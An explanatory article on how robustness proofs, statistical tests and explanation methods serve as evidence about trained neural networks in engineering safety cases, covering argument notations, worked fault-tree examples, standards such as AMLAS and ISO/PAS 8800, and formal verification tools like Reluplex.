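# Explainability and robustness methods as evidence for lower-level properties of neural networks in safety cases

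## Safety cases and the lower-level properties of a neural network

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or independent assessor uses it to decide whether the system may go into service. European safety engineers have used safety cases for decades, and British regulation requires them for nuclear energy, as Dong, Huang and colleagues note in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021).

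Many newer systems contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. A safety case for such a system needs claims about the network itself, and two families of methods supply evidence for them. Robustness methods test or prove how stable the output is when the input is disturbed. Explainability methods describe which parts of the input, or of the network's internal workings, led to the output.

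### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is anything that supports the claim, such as a test report or a reliability analysis. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually through several layers of smaller claims.

A safety case for a hydraulic press might have the top claim that the press is acceptably safe for a trained operator in a particular workshop. The argument goes hazard by hazard, so it splits the top claim into two smaller ones: the press cannot close on a hand, and a burst pipe cannot drop the ram. The first is supported by a test report on the light curtain that stops the press, and the second by a fault tree, which is a diagram of the component failures that would have to combine for the ram to fall. If the press can also catch fire, both smaller claims can be true and the top claim false.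 The case therefore also needs to state that the hazard analysis found every credible hazard. This kind of statement, which spells out an assumption that a step of the argument needs, is called a side-claim.

Engineers usually draw these arguments as diagrams in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its reference text is now the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). GSN puts claims in rectangles, reasoning steps in parallelograms and evidence in circles, and calls them goals, strategies and solutions respectively. The other notation, which the safety consultancy Adelard developed and describes in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, calls these elements claims, arguments and evidence. Engineers can convert diagrams from one notation to the other fairly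 easily.

In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, whereas in CAE, an assumption that needs justifying becomes a side-claim with its own evidence. The CAE approach is better for neural networks because their safety cases depend so heavily on assumptions. Neither notation makes an argument sound, and SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

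### A trained function with no written specification

Mathematically, a neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from about the smallest one possible, with a single input $x$:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 2x + 1)$$

Training would set the constants 2 and 1. A practical network chains thousands to billions of such operations, and training adjusts the constants, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest probability.

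For older kinds of program, the correct output can often be defined exactly. Albarghouthi recalls that Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1949, and could do so because the program computed factorials, which have a mathematical definition. Nobody has such a definition for "this photograph shows a cat", and developers turn to neural networks for exactly the tasks that lack one. They use training examples in place of a specification. According to *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020), these examples give at best an incomplete description of the problem.

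This undercuts most of the evidence that safety engineers normally collect about software. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) describes how this evidence is produced in aviation. Developers break the system requirements into high-level requirements, break those into low-level requirements and a software architecture, and then write source code. They test the code against both levels of requirement. They also measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests ran, because code that no test reaches may be dead or may do something that no requirement specifies.

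Each of these activities can still be carried out on a neural network, but yields very little. The source code consists of multiplications and additions that look much the same whether the network recognises pedestrians or tumours, so a reviewer can confirm the arithmetic and learn nothing about pedestrians. One ordinary test executes nearly all of the code, so full coverage is easy to achieve but uninformative. No requirement explains why a particular weight has the value it has. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report for the European aviation regulator, EASA, which calls the link from requirements to implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also treats the network's output as non-deterministic, which is too strong for an ordinary classifier because, once training ends, the same image gets the same label every time, although that label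 still cannot be traced to a requirement.

According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers have reconciled machine learning with the conventional aviation certification process up to level C, the middle of five levels of criticality, for a few applications such as recognising runway signs. For the more critical levels they need other evidence, and much of it must concern the trained network directly.

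### Properties of the network itself

A lower-level property is a property of the trained network, not of the whole system or its effects. For example, a network might keep the label "red light" when the photograph gets slightly darker. Stopping at red lights is not a lower-level property, because it also depends on the car's brakes, the planning software and the road.

Most properties that researchers study have the form Albarghouthi gives: for any input that meets some condition, the network produces an output that meets another. The most common input condition is closeness to a known example. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance, the radius, of a given input. For example, a greyscale image $c$ of a handwritten 7 might have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If each pixel can change independently by at most 0.1, the possible images form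 the norm ball of radius 0.1 around $c$. Distance here means the largest change in any single pixel, called the $L_\infty$ norm.

This ball contains a copy of the 7 that is 0.05 brighter all over, but not a copy with one white dot in a black corner, because that pixel has changed by 1. A person might barely notice the dot, so the ball only roughly matches the set of images that look the same, and other ways of measuring distance would include different images. Even if pixels can take only the 256 grey levels of a common image file, the ball contains more than $10^{1100}$ images, too many to test one by one.

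A classifier $f$ has local robustness at $c$ if it gives the same output for every input in a stated norm ball, or in some other stated set of disturbances such as small rotations:

$$f(x) = f(c) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - c\|_\infty \le 0.1$$

If the network labels $c$ correctly but mislabels another image in the ball, that image is an adversarial example. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define the robustness radius $\rho(f,x)$ as the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that gets a different label. They observe that only a constant classifier can keep this radius above a fixed minimum everywhere. Any other classifier has a boundary between two labels, and the radius is close to zero for inputs right beside it. A sensible robustness claim is therefore about particular inputs, or about a share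 of the inputs from some distribution.

The constant classifier also shows why robustness is not the same as being right. Dong and colleagues imagine a classifier that answers "dog" whatever the image. No disturbance ever changes its answer, so it is perfectly robust at every image and for every radius, and it is useless. The property that excludes it is astuteness, or robustness to the true label: throughout the region, the output is both stable and correct. Wang and colleagues turn this into a number for a whole distribution $D$ of inputs $x$ with true labels $y$:

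$$\mathrm{Ast}_D(f, r) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(\rho(f,x) \ge r \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = y\big)$$

If one image in ten shows a dog, the "dog" classifier scores 1 for robustness and 0.1 for astuteness.

Astuteness is harder to establish because it requires knowing the right label for every image in the ball, and people have labelled only the one in the centre. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that images of different classes lie at least $2r$ apart in the four image datasets it examines. According to Dong and colleagues, $r$ is normally three to seven times the radius that robustness studies use. If the same gap separates images outside the datasets, the centre's label holds for the whole ball. This condition is an assumption about the world, not the network, and it belongs in the safety case as a side-claim.

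Local robustness is also all-or-nothing: one bad image among $10^{1100}$ destroys it. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argue that most applications can tolerate some risk, and that the useful question is how likely a violation is. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the output stays correct when a disturbance comes at random from a stated distribution. For a region $\eta$ with true label $y$, and a distribution $p$ over the inputs in that region,

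$$R(\eta, y) = \int_{\eta} \mathbf{1}\{f(x) = y\}\; p(x)\, dx$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose random sensor noise flips the label once in a million draws. The network then lacks local robustness but has a probabilistic robustness of 0.999999. For a camera in the rain that may be plenty. It is poor protection against a person who goes looking for the bad image on purpose.

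Engineers can sometimes write input-output rules that don't concern disturbances. The best-known case is a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from other traffic. Its inputs are distances, speeds and angles, and it scores each possible manoeuvre, with the lowest score winning. Under one rule that Albarghouthi quotes, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 when an intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the network's own aircraft is fast. Such rules are precise, but it takes an expert in collision avoidance to think of them, and the expert may miss cases. Albarghouthi is among those who consider specification harder than verification.

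Two networks can also agree on every test image while relying on different parts of the input, which is why a safety case may claim that a network relies on relevant features. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a model that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. Clinicians can compare the measurements that most influenced its predictions with those they would expect to matter. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the explanation matches what the network computes, which is often in doubt. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposed framework for the British health service, includes such explanations in the clinical safety case as supporting rather than conclusive evidence.

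Stability of explanations means that nearly identical inputs with the same output should get nearly identical explanations. If making a chest X-ray one percent brighter moves the highlighted area from the lung to the edge of the film, the explanation is not sound evidence for a claim about relevant features. Stability is a property of the network and the explanation method together, so either may cause a failure.

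Finally, a claim may concern whether a network contains a particular internal mechanism. For instance, a developer might want to show that a traffic-sign network has no mechanism that responds specifically to a small yellow sticker. An attacker could have planted such a mechanism through the training images, and ordinary tests will miss it if no test image has the sticker. Albarghouthi's form of property cannot express this claim because it covers only the network's inputs and outputs.

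### How often the network is wrong in use

To say how often errors will happen, one needs to know what the network will be looking at. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the network will meet in use. The probability of misclassification, or pmi, is the chance that the network misclassifies the next input from that distribution. Dong and colleagues write it as

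$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \mathbf{1}\{f \text{ misclassifies } x\}\; \mathrm{Op}(x)\, dx$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs and $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the operational profile. The measure adapts an older one, the probability of failure on demand, which engineers use for equipment such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant.

Suppose a traffic light classifier misreads one image in 10,000 by day and one in 100 by night. On a route where a tenth of the images are taken at night, its pmi is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109. On a route where half are taken at night, the same network has a pmi of 0.00505, more than four times as high. A claim about pmi therefore needs evidence about where the network will be used as well as about the network itself.

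The formula also counts every error equally, although misreading a red light as green may kill someone, while misreading green as red only causes a delay. Dong and colleagues therefore want only safety-related errors counted when the number is used in a safety case. The definition further assumes that successive inputs are independent, which is hard to justify for a video camera that captures nearly identical images many times a second.

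The central difficulty, according to Zhao and colleagues, is that methods for verifying neural networks can support low-level claims, such as local robustness at a given input, but do not by themselves justify a claim that the system is safe. For example, an engineer might prove the traffic-light classifier astute at 10,000 photographs, with a radius of 0.1 around each. A signal in thick fog, or half behind a branch, would probably lie outside all 10,000 balls. The proof does not establish how often the car will meet such a signal, whether a second sensor would catch the mistake, or whether a wrong label at that distance would matter. Argument patterns and standards set out the further claims needed to show that the system is safe, and a calculation that combines many local results into a pmi can supply part of that argument.

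## How an argument divides a safety claim into claims about the network

Dong and colleagues build a safety argument for an underwater vehicle that inspects oil pipelines and the power cables of wind farms. The argument starts from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and works down to claims about individual photographs. They write it in CAE, which has five standard types of step: substitution, decomposition, concretion, calculation and evidence incorporation.

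The vehicle, which was tested in a simulator, carries a stereo camera. A neural network labels the objects in the camera's images, and the planning software uses those labels to choose a path. If the network mislabels a pipeline, the vehicle may come too close and damage it.

### From the vehicle to a single photograph

The claim that the vehicle is "acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the argument replaces it with the claim that the vehicle meets every safety requirement on a list. One requirement is that the vehicle stays at least a minimum distance from any pipeline it inspects. This step is a substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent. The side-claim is that a vehicle that meets the requirements is acceptably safe. To support it, the engineers must show that the requirements are clear, cover every source of hazard and every applicable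 standard, and follow an accepted principle for deciding how much risk is tolerable.

A team of experts identifies the hazards through a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. The team examines each flow of data in the vehicle and asks what would happen if the data were, for example, late, wrong or missing. Wrong data passed from object recognition to path planning lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection, and misclassification is one cause. The team also proposes remedies, such as acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier, and a rule that the vehicle keeps well away when it is uncertain. Remedies can add new requirements, so the team repeats the study.

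The next step, decomposition, splits a claim into parts. Dong and colleagues separate numerical requirements from the others, then use a fault tree to divide the numerical ones among the vehicle's components. The top of the tree is "loss of safe distance", and one of the events at the bottom is a misclassified object. The side-claim is that the fault tree analysis is sufficient, which would be false if it left out an important way for the vehicle to get too close.

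Engineers need a numerical safety target for the whole vehicle before they can derive one for the classifier. Dong and colleagues do not set a target for the vehicle, but suggest basing it on the safety record of the human divers and remote operators who do this work today. French railway law similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. However, Dong and colleagues find that hardly anyone has collected the data on divers and operators.

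Some invented figures show how the division works. Suppose the operator accepts one loss of safe distance in 1,000 missions and allots half of that, 0.0005 per mission, to mistakes by the classifier. Suppose also that a mistake only matters if the sonar then fails to give a warning, which happens one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the tree multiplies their probabilities, so the classifier may mislead the planner in at most 0.0005 / 0.01 = 5 percent of missions. If each mission has 500 images of the pipeline and one wrong label is enough to mislead the planner, the probability of misclassification $\lambda$ must satisfy

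$$1 - (1 - \lambda)^{500} \le 0.05$$

which gives $\lambda \le 0.0001$, or one image in 10,000. This treats the images as independent too.

The result is very sensitive to the assumption about the sonar. If whatever confuses the camera also disturbs the sonar, so that the sonar fails one time in five when the classifier is wrong, the limit becomes one image in 200,000, even though the network hasn't changed. Dong and colleagues expect engineers to repeat such what-if calculations several times, and to retrain the network or improve other components until the tree meets its target.

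The claim "The classifier recognises pipelines reliably enough" has now become "its pmi is at most 0.0001". Giving a vague term a precise definition is called concretion, and it usually loses part of the original meaning. Object recognition also includes locating the object, detecting it in time and tracking it from image to image, but Dong and colleagues leave the claims about these three functions undeveloped.

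A calculation step then derives the pmi from claims about small regions of the input space, with more weight on regions that the vehicle will meet more often. For example, one claim might be that the network mislabels at most one in a million of the images within 0.06 of a certain photograph of a pipe. Dong and colleagues chose the radius of 0.06 after estimating how far apart the images of different objects lie. Finally, evidence incorporation attaches a result that directly supports a claim, in this case a program's estimate of how often the network mislabels images in that region.

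These last steps also have side-claims. The photographs must represent what the vehicle will see, the label at the centre of each ball must be right for the whole ball, and the estimates for different regions must be independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. Their photographs also come from a simulated pool containing six kinds of object, so a safety case for a real vehicle would need evidence that the simulation resembles the sea. Almost all of these side-claims would need the same evidence even if the estimate for each ball improved.

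### A stop sign, with thresholds

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, takes a similar approach for a car that must recognise stop signs, starting from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. A camera takes many frames of each sign as the car approaches, so missing the sign in one frame does little harm. After considering the frame rate and the braking distance, Hawkins requires the network to detect a stop sign, in its correct location, in 95 percent of the frames where one exists within 80 metres. Further requirements limit false detections and allow a position error of at most 1.2 metres.

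Developers cannot easily train or select a network against three separate requirements, one of them in metres. Hawkins therefore replaces them with a single score, mean average precision, which combines how many signs the network detects, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The score must be at least 0.90, and the robustness requirement is that it stays at or above that level across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. As evidence, tests and formal verification show that the chosen network keeps the required score up to a haze level of 0.5.

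Two of these steps need more support than the rest. A combined score can stay the same when the network misses more signs, if it also raises fewer false alarms, so Hawkins asks for a justification that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. The fog test is meant to show that the network spots signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Testing at a haze level of 0.5 cannot show this until someone measures how well drivers see at that level.

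### Where published patterns put robustness and explanations

Engineers usually base such an argument on a pattern, which is a template with blanks for the particular system, requirements and evidence. The University of York has produced several patterns for machine learning, and they differ in where they place evidence about robustness and explanations.

The most detailed method is AMLAS, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a piece of the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake and reports that the process produces 34 items of evidence.

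In AMLAS, the safety requirements for a network must always cover performance and robustness. The argument has a branch for each, and every requirement needs at least one verification activity, such as a test on data the developers have never seen. Interpretability, meaning how well people can understand the network, gets a branch only if it affects the system's safety. For example, clinicians might need to see why a network recommends an urgent referral to catch its mistakes. AMLAS suggests testing interpretability by giving experts the explanations and checking whether they can use them.

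Hawkins and colleagues define robustness broadly, as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it. Their examples include flooded roads and failed sensors. A proof about a norm ball covers a small part of this. They point out that robustness around one image to pixel changes below 0.06, the same radius as in the underwater study, is little evidence of how a network will perform in rain. AMLAS therefore requires a formal proof to come with a written justification that the proved property adequately represents the safety requirement.

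*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) places the same evidence outside the main argument. The main argument has a single claim, that the network meets its safety requirements in its operating context, and verification results support it directly. The paper marks six "assurance claim points" around this claim. A separate argument at each point must explain why readers should have confidence in something the main argument relies on, such as the test data or the network. The example argument for the network is that it performs well, is robust and is interpretable. The support for robustness includes evidence that extra training images improved it and that the developers have identified real situations in which the network is not robust.

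This placement affects what a bad result means. Under AMLAS, a network that fails its robustness test has failed a safety requirement, and the developers must change the network, the data or the requirement. Under the earlier pattern, the same failure may only lower confidence in the network, unless the safety requirements also include robustness. AMLAS is better for a property that the fault tree depends on, because someone must then state how much robustness is enough. Explanations often belong in the confidence argument, since few systems have a hazard that an explanation directly prevents.

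Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, give explanations an argument of their own. The top claim is that the network is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three claims support it:

- Right method: the method explains the correct thing, and does so faithfully.
- Right context: the explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
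- Right format: the audience can understand the way the explanation is presented.

A doctor may need an explanation beside every diagnosis, whereas an investigator may need one from a self-driving car only after a crash.

The claim about method is the hardest to support. Many explanation methods approximate the network after training, and Ward and Habli list three ways even a close approximation can mislead. The approximation may not capture causes, several different explanations may fit equally well, and a small change to the input may greatly alter the explanation. Users can find an explanation convincing in all three cases, so their satisfaction is not evidence that it is faithful to the network.

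Ward and Habli's worked example avoids the problem by relying on the structure of the system. The system, from DeepMind, uses two networks to diagnose eye disease. The first turns a scan into a map of the tissues in the eye, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can read the map and compare it with the scan. Ward and Habli call this method faithful by definition, because the map is a real stage of the computation. The method is faithful to the overall structure, but it does not explain what happens inside either network. If the second network gives the wrong diagnosis for a correct map, the map does not help explain why.

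### Why the evidence should be trusted

A test report can be accurate and still not support the claim above it. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, examine what has to be true for it to do so. They describe a network $f$ by a contract: for any input $x$ that meets the assumptions $A$, the output should meet the guarantee $G$. An assumption might be that objects hide part of a pedestrian, and the guarantee that the network still finds the pedestrian. Engineers take a sample $s$ of inputs, measure a score $E(s)$ and compare it with a target $t$. In slightly simplified form, the evidence supports the claim if

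$$E(s) > t \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr\big(G(x, f(x)) \mid A(x)\big) > p$$

where $p$ is the performance that the safety case needs. The test itself establishes only the left side. For the arrow, Burton and colleagues require four further claims:

- The sample can reveal the faults that would break the requirement.
- The sample is representative of the inputs in use.
- The measured score correlates with the performance that matters.
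- The result extends from the sample to all inputs, even where failures have causes that nobody has thought of.

Proofs about norm balls support the first claim well for tiny disturbances, because a correct proof rules out every fault inside a ball. They support the fourth claim poorly, since they cover no inputs outside the balls. An ordinary test set has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Burton and colleagues find it realistic but poorly suited to revealing a lack of robustness, and likely to share the biases of the training data. They conclude that a convincing case will need a combination of methods.

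Burton and colleagues also use an explanation method to examine a test set. They trained a small network to detect pedestrians and searched it for feature maps, which are grids of internal values, that respond to the lower half of the body. They then masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian in 383 street photographs. One feature map was active in 85 percent of the original images but only 5 percent of the masked ones. They conclude that the network has learned to detect particular body parts, and that an overall count of missed pedestrians would not reveal this. A tester could respond by checking pedestrians with hidden legs separately from those with hidden heads. The experiment is weaker as evidence of danger, because the paper does not report how many masked pedestrians the network then missed. The researchers also chose feature maps that respond to legs, so a drop in activity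 when the legs were masked is unsurprising.

Confidence also depends on the tools. A faulty verification program might report that a false property has been proved, and an error in the training software might affect every network it produces. ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle specification behind the stop-sign example, has a clause on confidence in such software.

The tested network must also match the one in use. Lenses, image filters and buffers process an image before it reaches the network, and Burton and colleagues warn that training can make a network depend on their hidden effects. Developers may also reduce the precision of a network's arithmetic to fit it on a vehicle's computer. This slightly changes the function the network computes, so a robustness result for the original network may not hold for the modified one.

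### What standards and laws ask for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) published the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. Its introduction states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, because uses of AI in vehicles vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The specification calls for an assurance argument specific to each project. Verification must show that the AI system meets its safety requirements and give confidence that it has no unintended functions. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft includes training for robustness and saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image, in an annex of possible measures. The annex is informative, so developers need not use either.

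The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) surveys the methods, and Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft international standard, and ISO closed the vote on it in April 2026.

Under the draft of Part 3, which ISO (2025) circulated for comment, developers would have to list the disturbances the network should withstand and test it against them, separately and in meaningful combinations. They would set a threshold before each assessment, justify it, and repeat the tests while the network is in service. The draft contains no general pass mark. It also describes a property called relevance, which is how much each part of an input influences the output. Explanations can help assess relevance, but according to the draft, each one is valid for a single input and needs a person to interpret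 it, so generalising from a few amplifies that person's bias.

In aviation, EASA has issued guidance as a concept paper. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes it as EASA's first usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning, in which the system assists a human. A second issue in 2024 added Level 2, in which a human and the system work as a team. Under the guidance, developers should verify that a trained network is stable under small changes and robust in adverse conditions. The guidance also distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that a pilot needs in flight.

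The EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must protect these systems against adversarial examples where appropriate, and make sure the people who use them can interpret their output. The Act doesn't specify a perturbation radius, error rate or test method. These requirements don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which are covered by the rules of their own sectors, but those rules must take the requirements into account.

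### Whether rules should reach down to the network

All of these documents leave the numbers to the developer. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, argue that regulators should prescribe even less. In the newsletter of KAN, the German Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization, they say that legal requirements should focus on the claims essential for safety, which usually stand at the top of a safety case. A lower-level requirement may have no place in a valid argument for a particular system, and a rule that imposes it anyway restricts the design and may add cost without improving safety.

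For example, suppose the underwater vehicle's designers add a simple sonar device that stops it five metres from any solid object, whatever the camera shows. If the sonar is reliable enough, the classifier almost drops out of the fault tree for safe distance. A legal minimum for the classifier's robustness would then cost money and could even tempt the designers to leave out the sonar. Hawkins and colleagues similarly note in AMLAS that a backup without machine learning can reduce the requirements on the network.

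A top-level claim is very hard for an outsider to check. An assessor who receives a 300-page argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe has to find the weak step, and the developer has chosen which evidence to include. A laboratory can test a claim like "The network keeps its score up to this level of haze" in an afternoon and compare the results across manufacturers. Sensitivity to small disturbances is also a known weakness of neural networks, so a regulator has reason to ask about it in every case. Adler and Kläs note that AMLAS does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system. They describe a proposal in which one line of argument shows that developers have reduced the risk as far as practicable, and another shows with numbers that the reduction is enough. For a vehicle that depends on its camera, those numbers would have to include measurements of the network.

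The argument against lower-level rules is therefore strong when a rule sets a fixed pass mark, and much weaker when it only requires measurement. A regulator could require every developer to report robustness against a stated list of disturbances, and leave developers to explain in the safety case how much robustness is needed. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 comes close to this, but it allows developers who set no threshold at the start of a project to set one during development, based on how the network performs at that point. A team that sees its network fail on 4 percent of foggy images could then choose a limit of 5 percent, so an assessor would have to check the limit against the fault tree, as well as checking that the network meets it.

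## Mathematical proofs of robustness

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a neural network's output meets a condition for every input in a set. An engineer specifies the set, such as all images within 0.06 of a particular photograph of a pipe, and the condition, such as "pipe" getting the highest score. A program called a verifier then attempts the proof. If it succeeds, it rules out failures on every image in the set, including untested images that an attacker might spend months looking for.

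A verifier may fail to find a proof because the input set contains a counterexample, or because its arithmetic is too imprecise to prove that the network is robust on that set, even though it is. A very small network can illustrate the difference.

### A network with two inputs

Suppose the input $x_1$ can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and $x_2$ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. This is the norm ball of radius 0.1 around the point (1.0, 0.5). The network has two hidden units:

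$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.4)$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A unit is active if the number going into it is positive and inactive otherwise. The output is a margin,

$$m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.05$$

which is the score of the correct class minus the score of its only rival. The label is right wherever $m$ is positive. At the centre of the ball, $m$ is 0.35.

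Interval arithmetic bounds $m$ with the least computation, by tracking the lowest and highest values that each unit can take. Here $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does $h_1$. The input to $h_2$ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.3. Combining the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$ gives 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.05 = −0.05. This is a true lower bound on $m$, but it is negative, so it doesn't show whether $m$ stays positive. The bound is too pessimistic because $h_1$ only falls to 0.3 when $x_1$ is 0.9, and $h_2$ only rises to 0.3 when $x_1$ is 1.1, so the two can't happen together.

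A better bound keeps track of how both units depend on the same inputs. Between −0.1 and 0.3, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends. Therefore

$$h_2 \le 0.75\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1.3)$$

The other unit is always active, so $h_1$ is exactly $x_1 - x_2$. Substituting both into the margin gives

$$m \ge 0.25\,x_1 - 1.75\,x_2 + 0.925$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.6$, where it equals 0.10. This is positive, so the network gives the correct label everywhere in the ball.

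The straight line overestimates $h_2$ in the middle of its range, so to find the exact minimum we treat the two states of $h_2$ separately. Where $h_2$ is inactive, $m = x_1 - x_2 - 0.05$ and $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 1.4, so $m$ is at least 0.35. Where $h_2$ is active, $x_1$ cancels out and $m = 1.35 - 2x_2$, which is at least 0.15. The minimum over the whole ball is therefore 0.15.

Bound propagation applies the first two kinds of calculation to a real network. It computes each layer's bounds from those of the previous layer, and the last layer yields a bound on the margin.

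### Why exact answers are expensive

A sound verifier never certifies a false property. Bound propagation is sound because each step can only overestimate the range of possible outputs. It is incomplete, however, because it cannot settle some questions no matter how long it runs. If the constant in the margin were 0.17 instead of 0.05, the linear bound would be −0.02 and the true minimum 0.03, so the property would hold but the linear bound would not prove it.

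Splitting on $h_2$ would still prove it. Verifiers automate this with branch and bound, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin for the whole set. If the bound is negative, it picks a ReLU that could be active or inactive, makes one subproblem for each state, and bounds both. It splits again wherever the bound is still negative, and the property holds once every branch has a positive bound. Ren and colleagues found that a split almost never makes the bound worse, so their method splits several ReLUs at once and then searches back for the point where the bound turned positive. This cut the average time by 17 to 30 percent.

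With every ReLU fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find its exact minimum. Branch and bound is therefore complete if it can run for long enough. It can also return counterexamples. If the constant were 0.25, the input (1.0, 0.6) would give a margin of −0.05, and running the network on it would confirm the failure.

Verification can involve too many cases to check one by one. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) combinations of active and inactive units. Good bounds rule out most of them, but there is reason to think that no method can always avoid exponential growth in cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that always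 finds one quickly. Such a method would also quickly solve a great many other hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that it exists.

The usual way to show this is to rewrite a known hard problem as a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a statement such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 0 when that clause is true and 1 when it is false. Adding up one such unit per clause gives 0 exactly when every clause is true. Inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so the network needs a second output that is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, the sum of $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over every input $x$ has this property. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether both outputs can be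 0 at the same time could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 13 tools in this annual contest answered correctly on all 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems in a similar way. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual questions are much easier.

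### From aircraft advisories to image classifiers

The first proofs about networks of practical size concerned ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft to which Albarghouthi's rule about slow, distant intruders applies. Its developers had a table of more than 2 GB that turned sensor readings into advice, and worried that it would not fit on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. An earlier approach to certification had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives advice in situations that were not simulated.

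Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, adapts a standard algorithm for linear programming. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output not to match, then repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits a ReLU into separate active and inactive cases only if that ReLU keeps needing repair. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. Other verification tools of the time could handle a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

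Reluplex proved the rule about distant intruders for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder straight ahead. For one network, it found a counterexample to a rule about which advice may follow "weak left".

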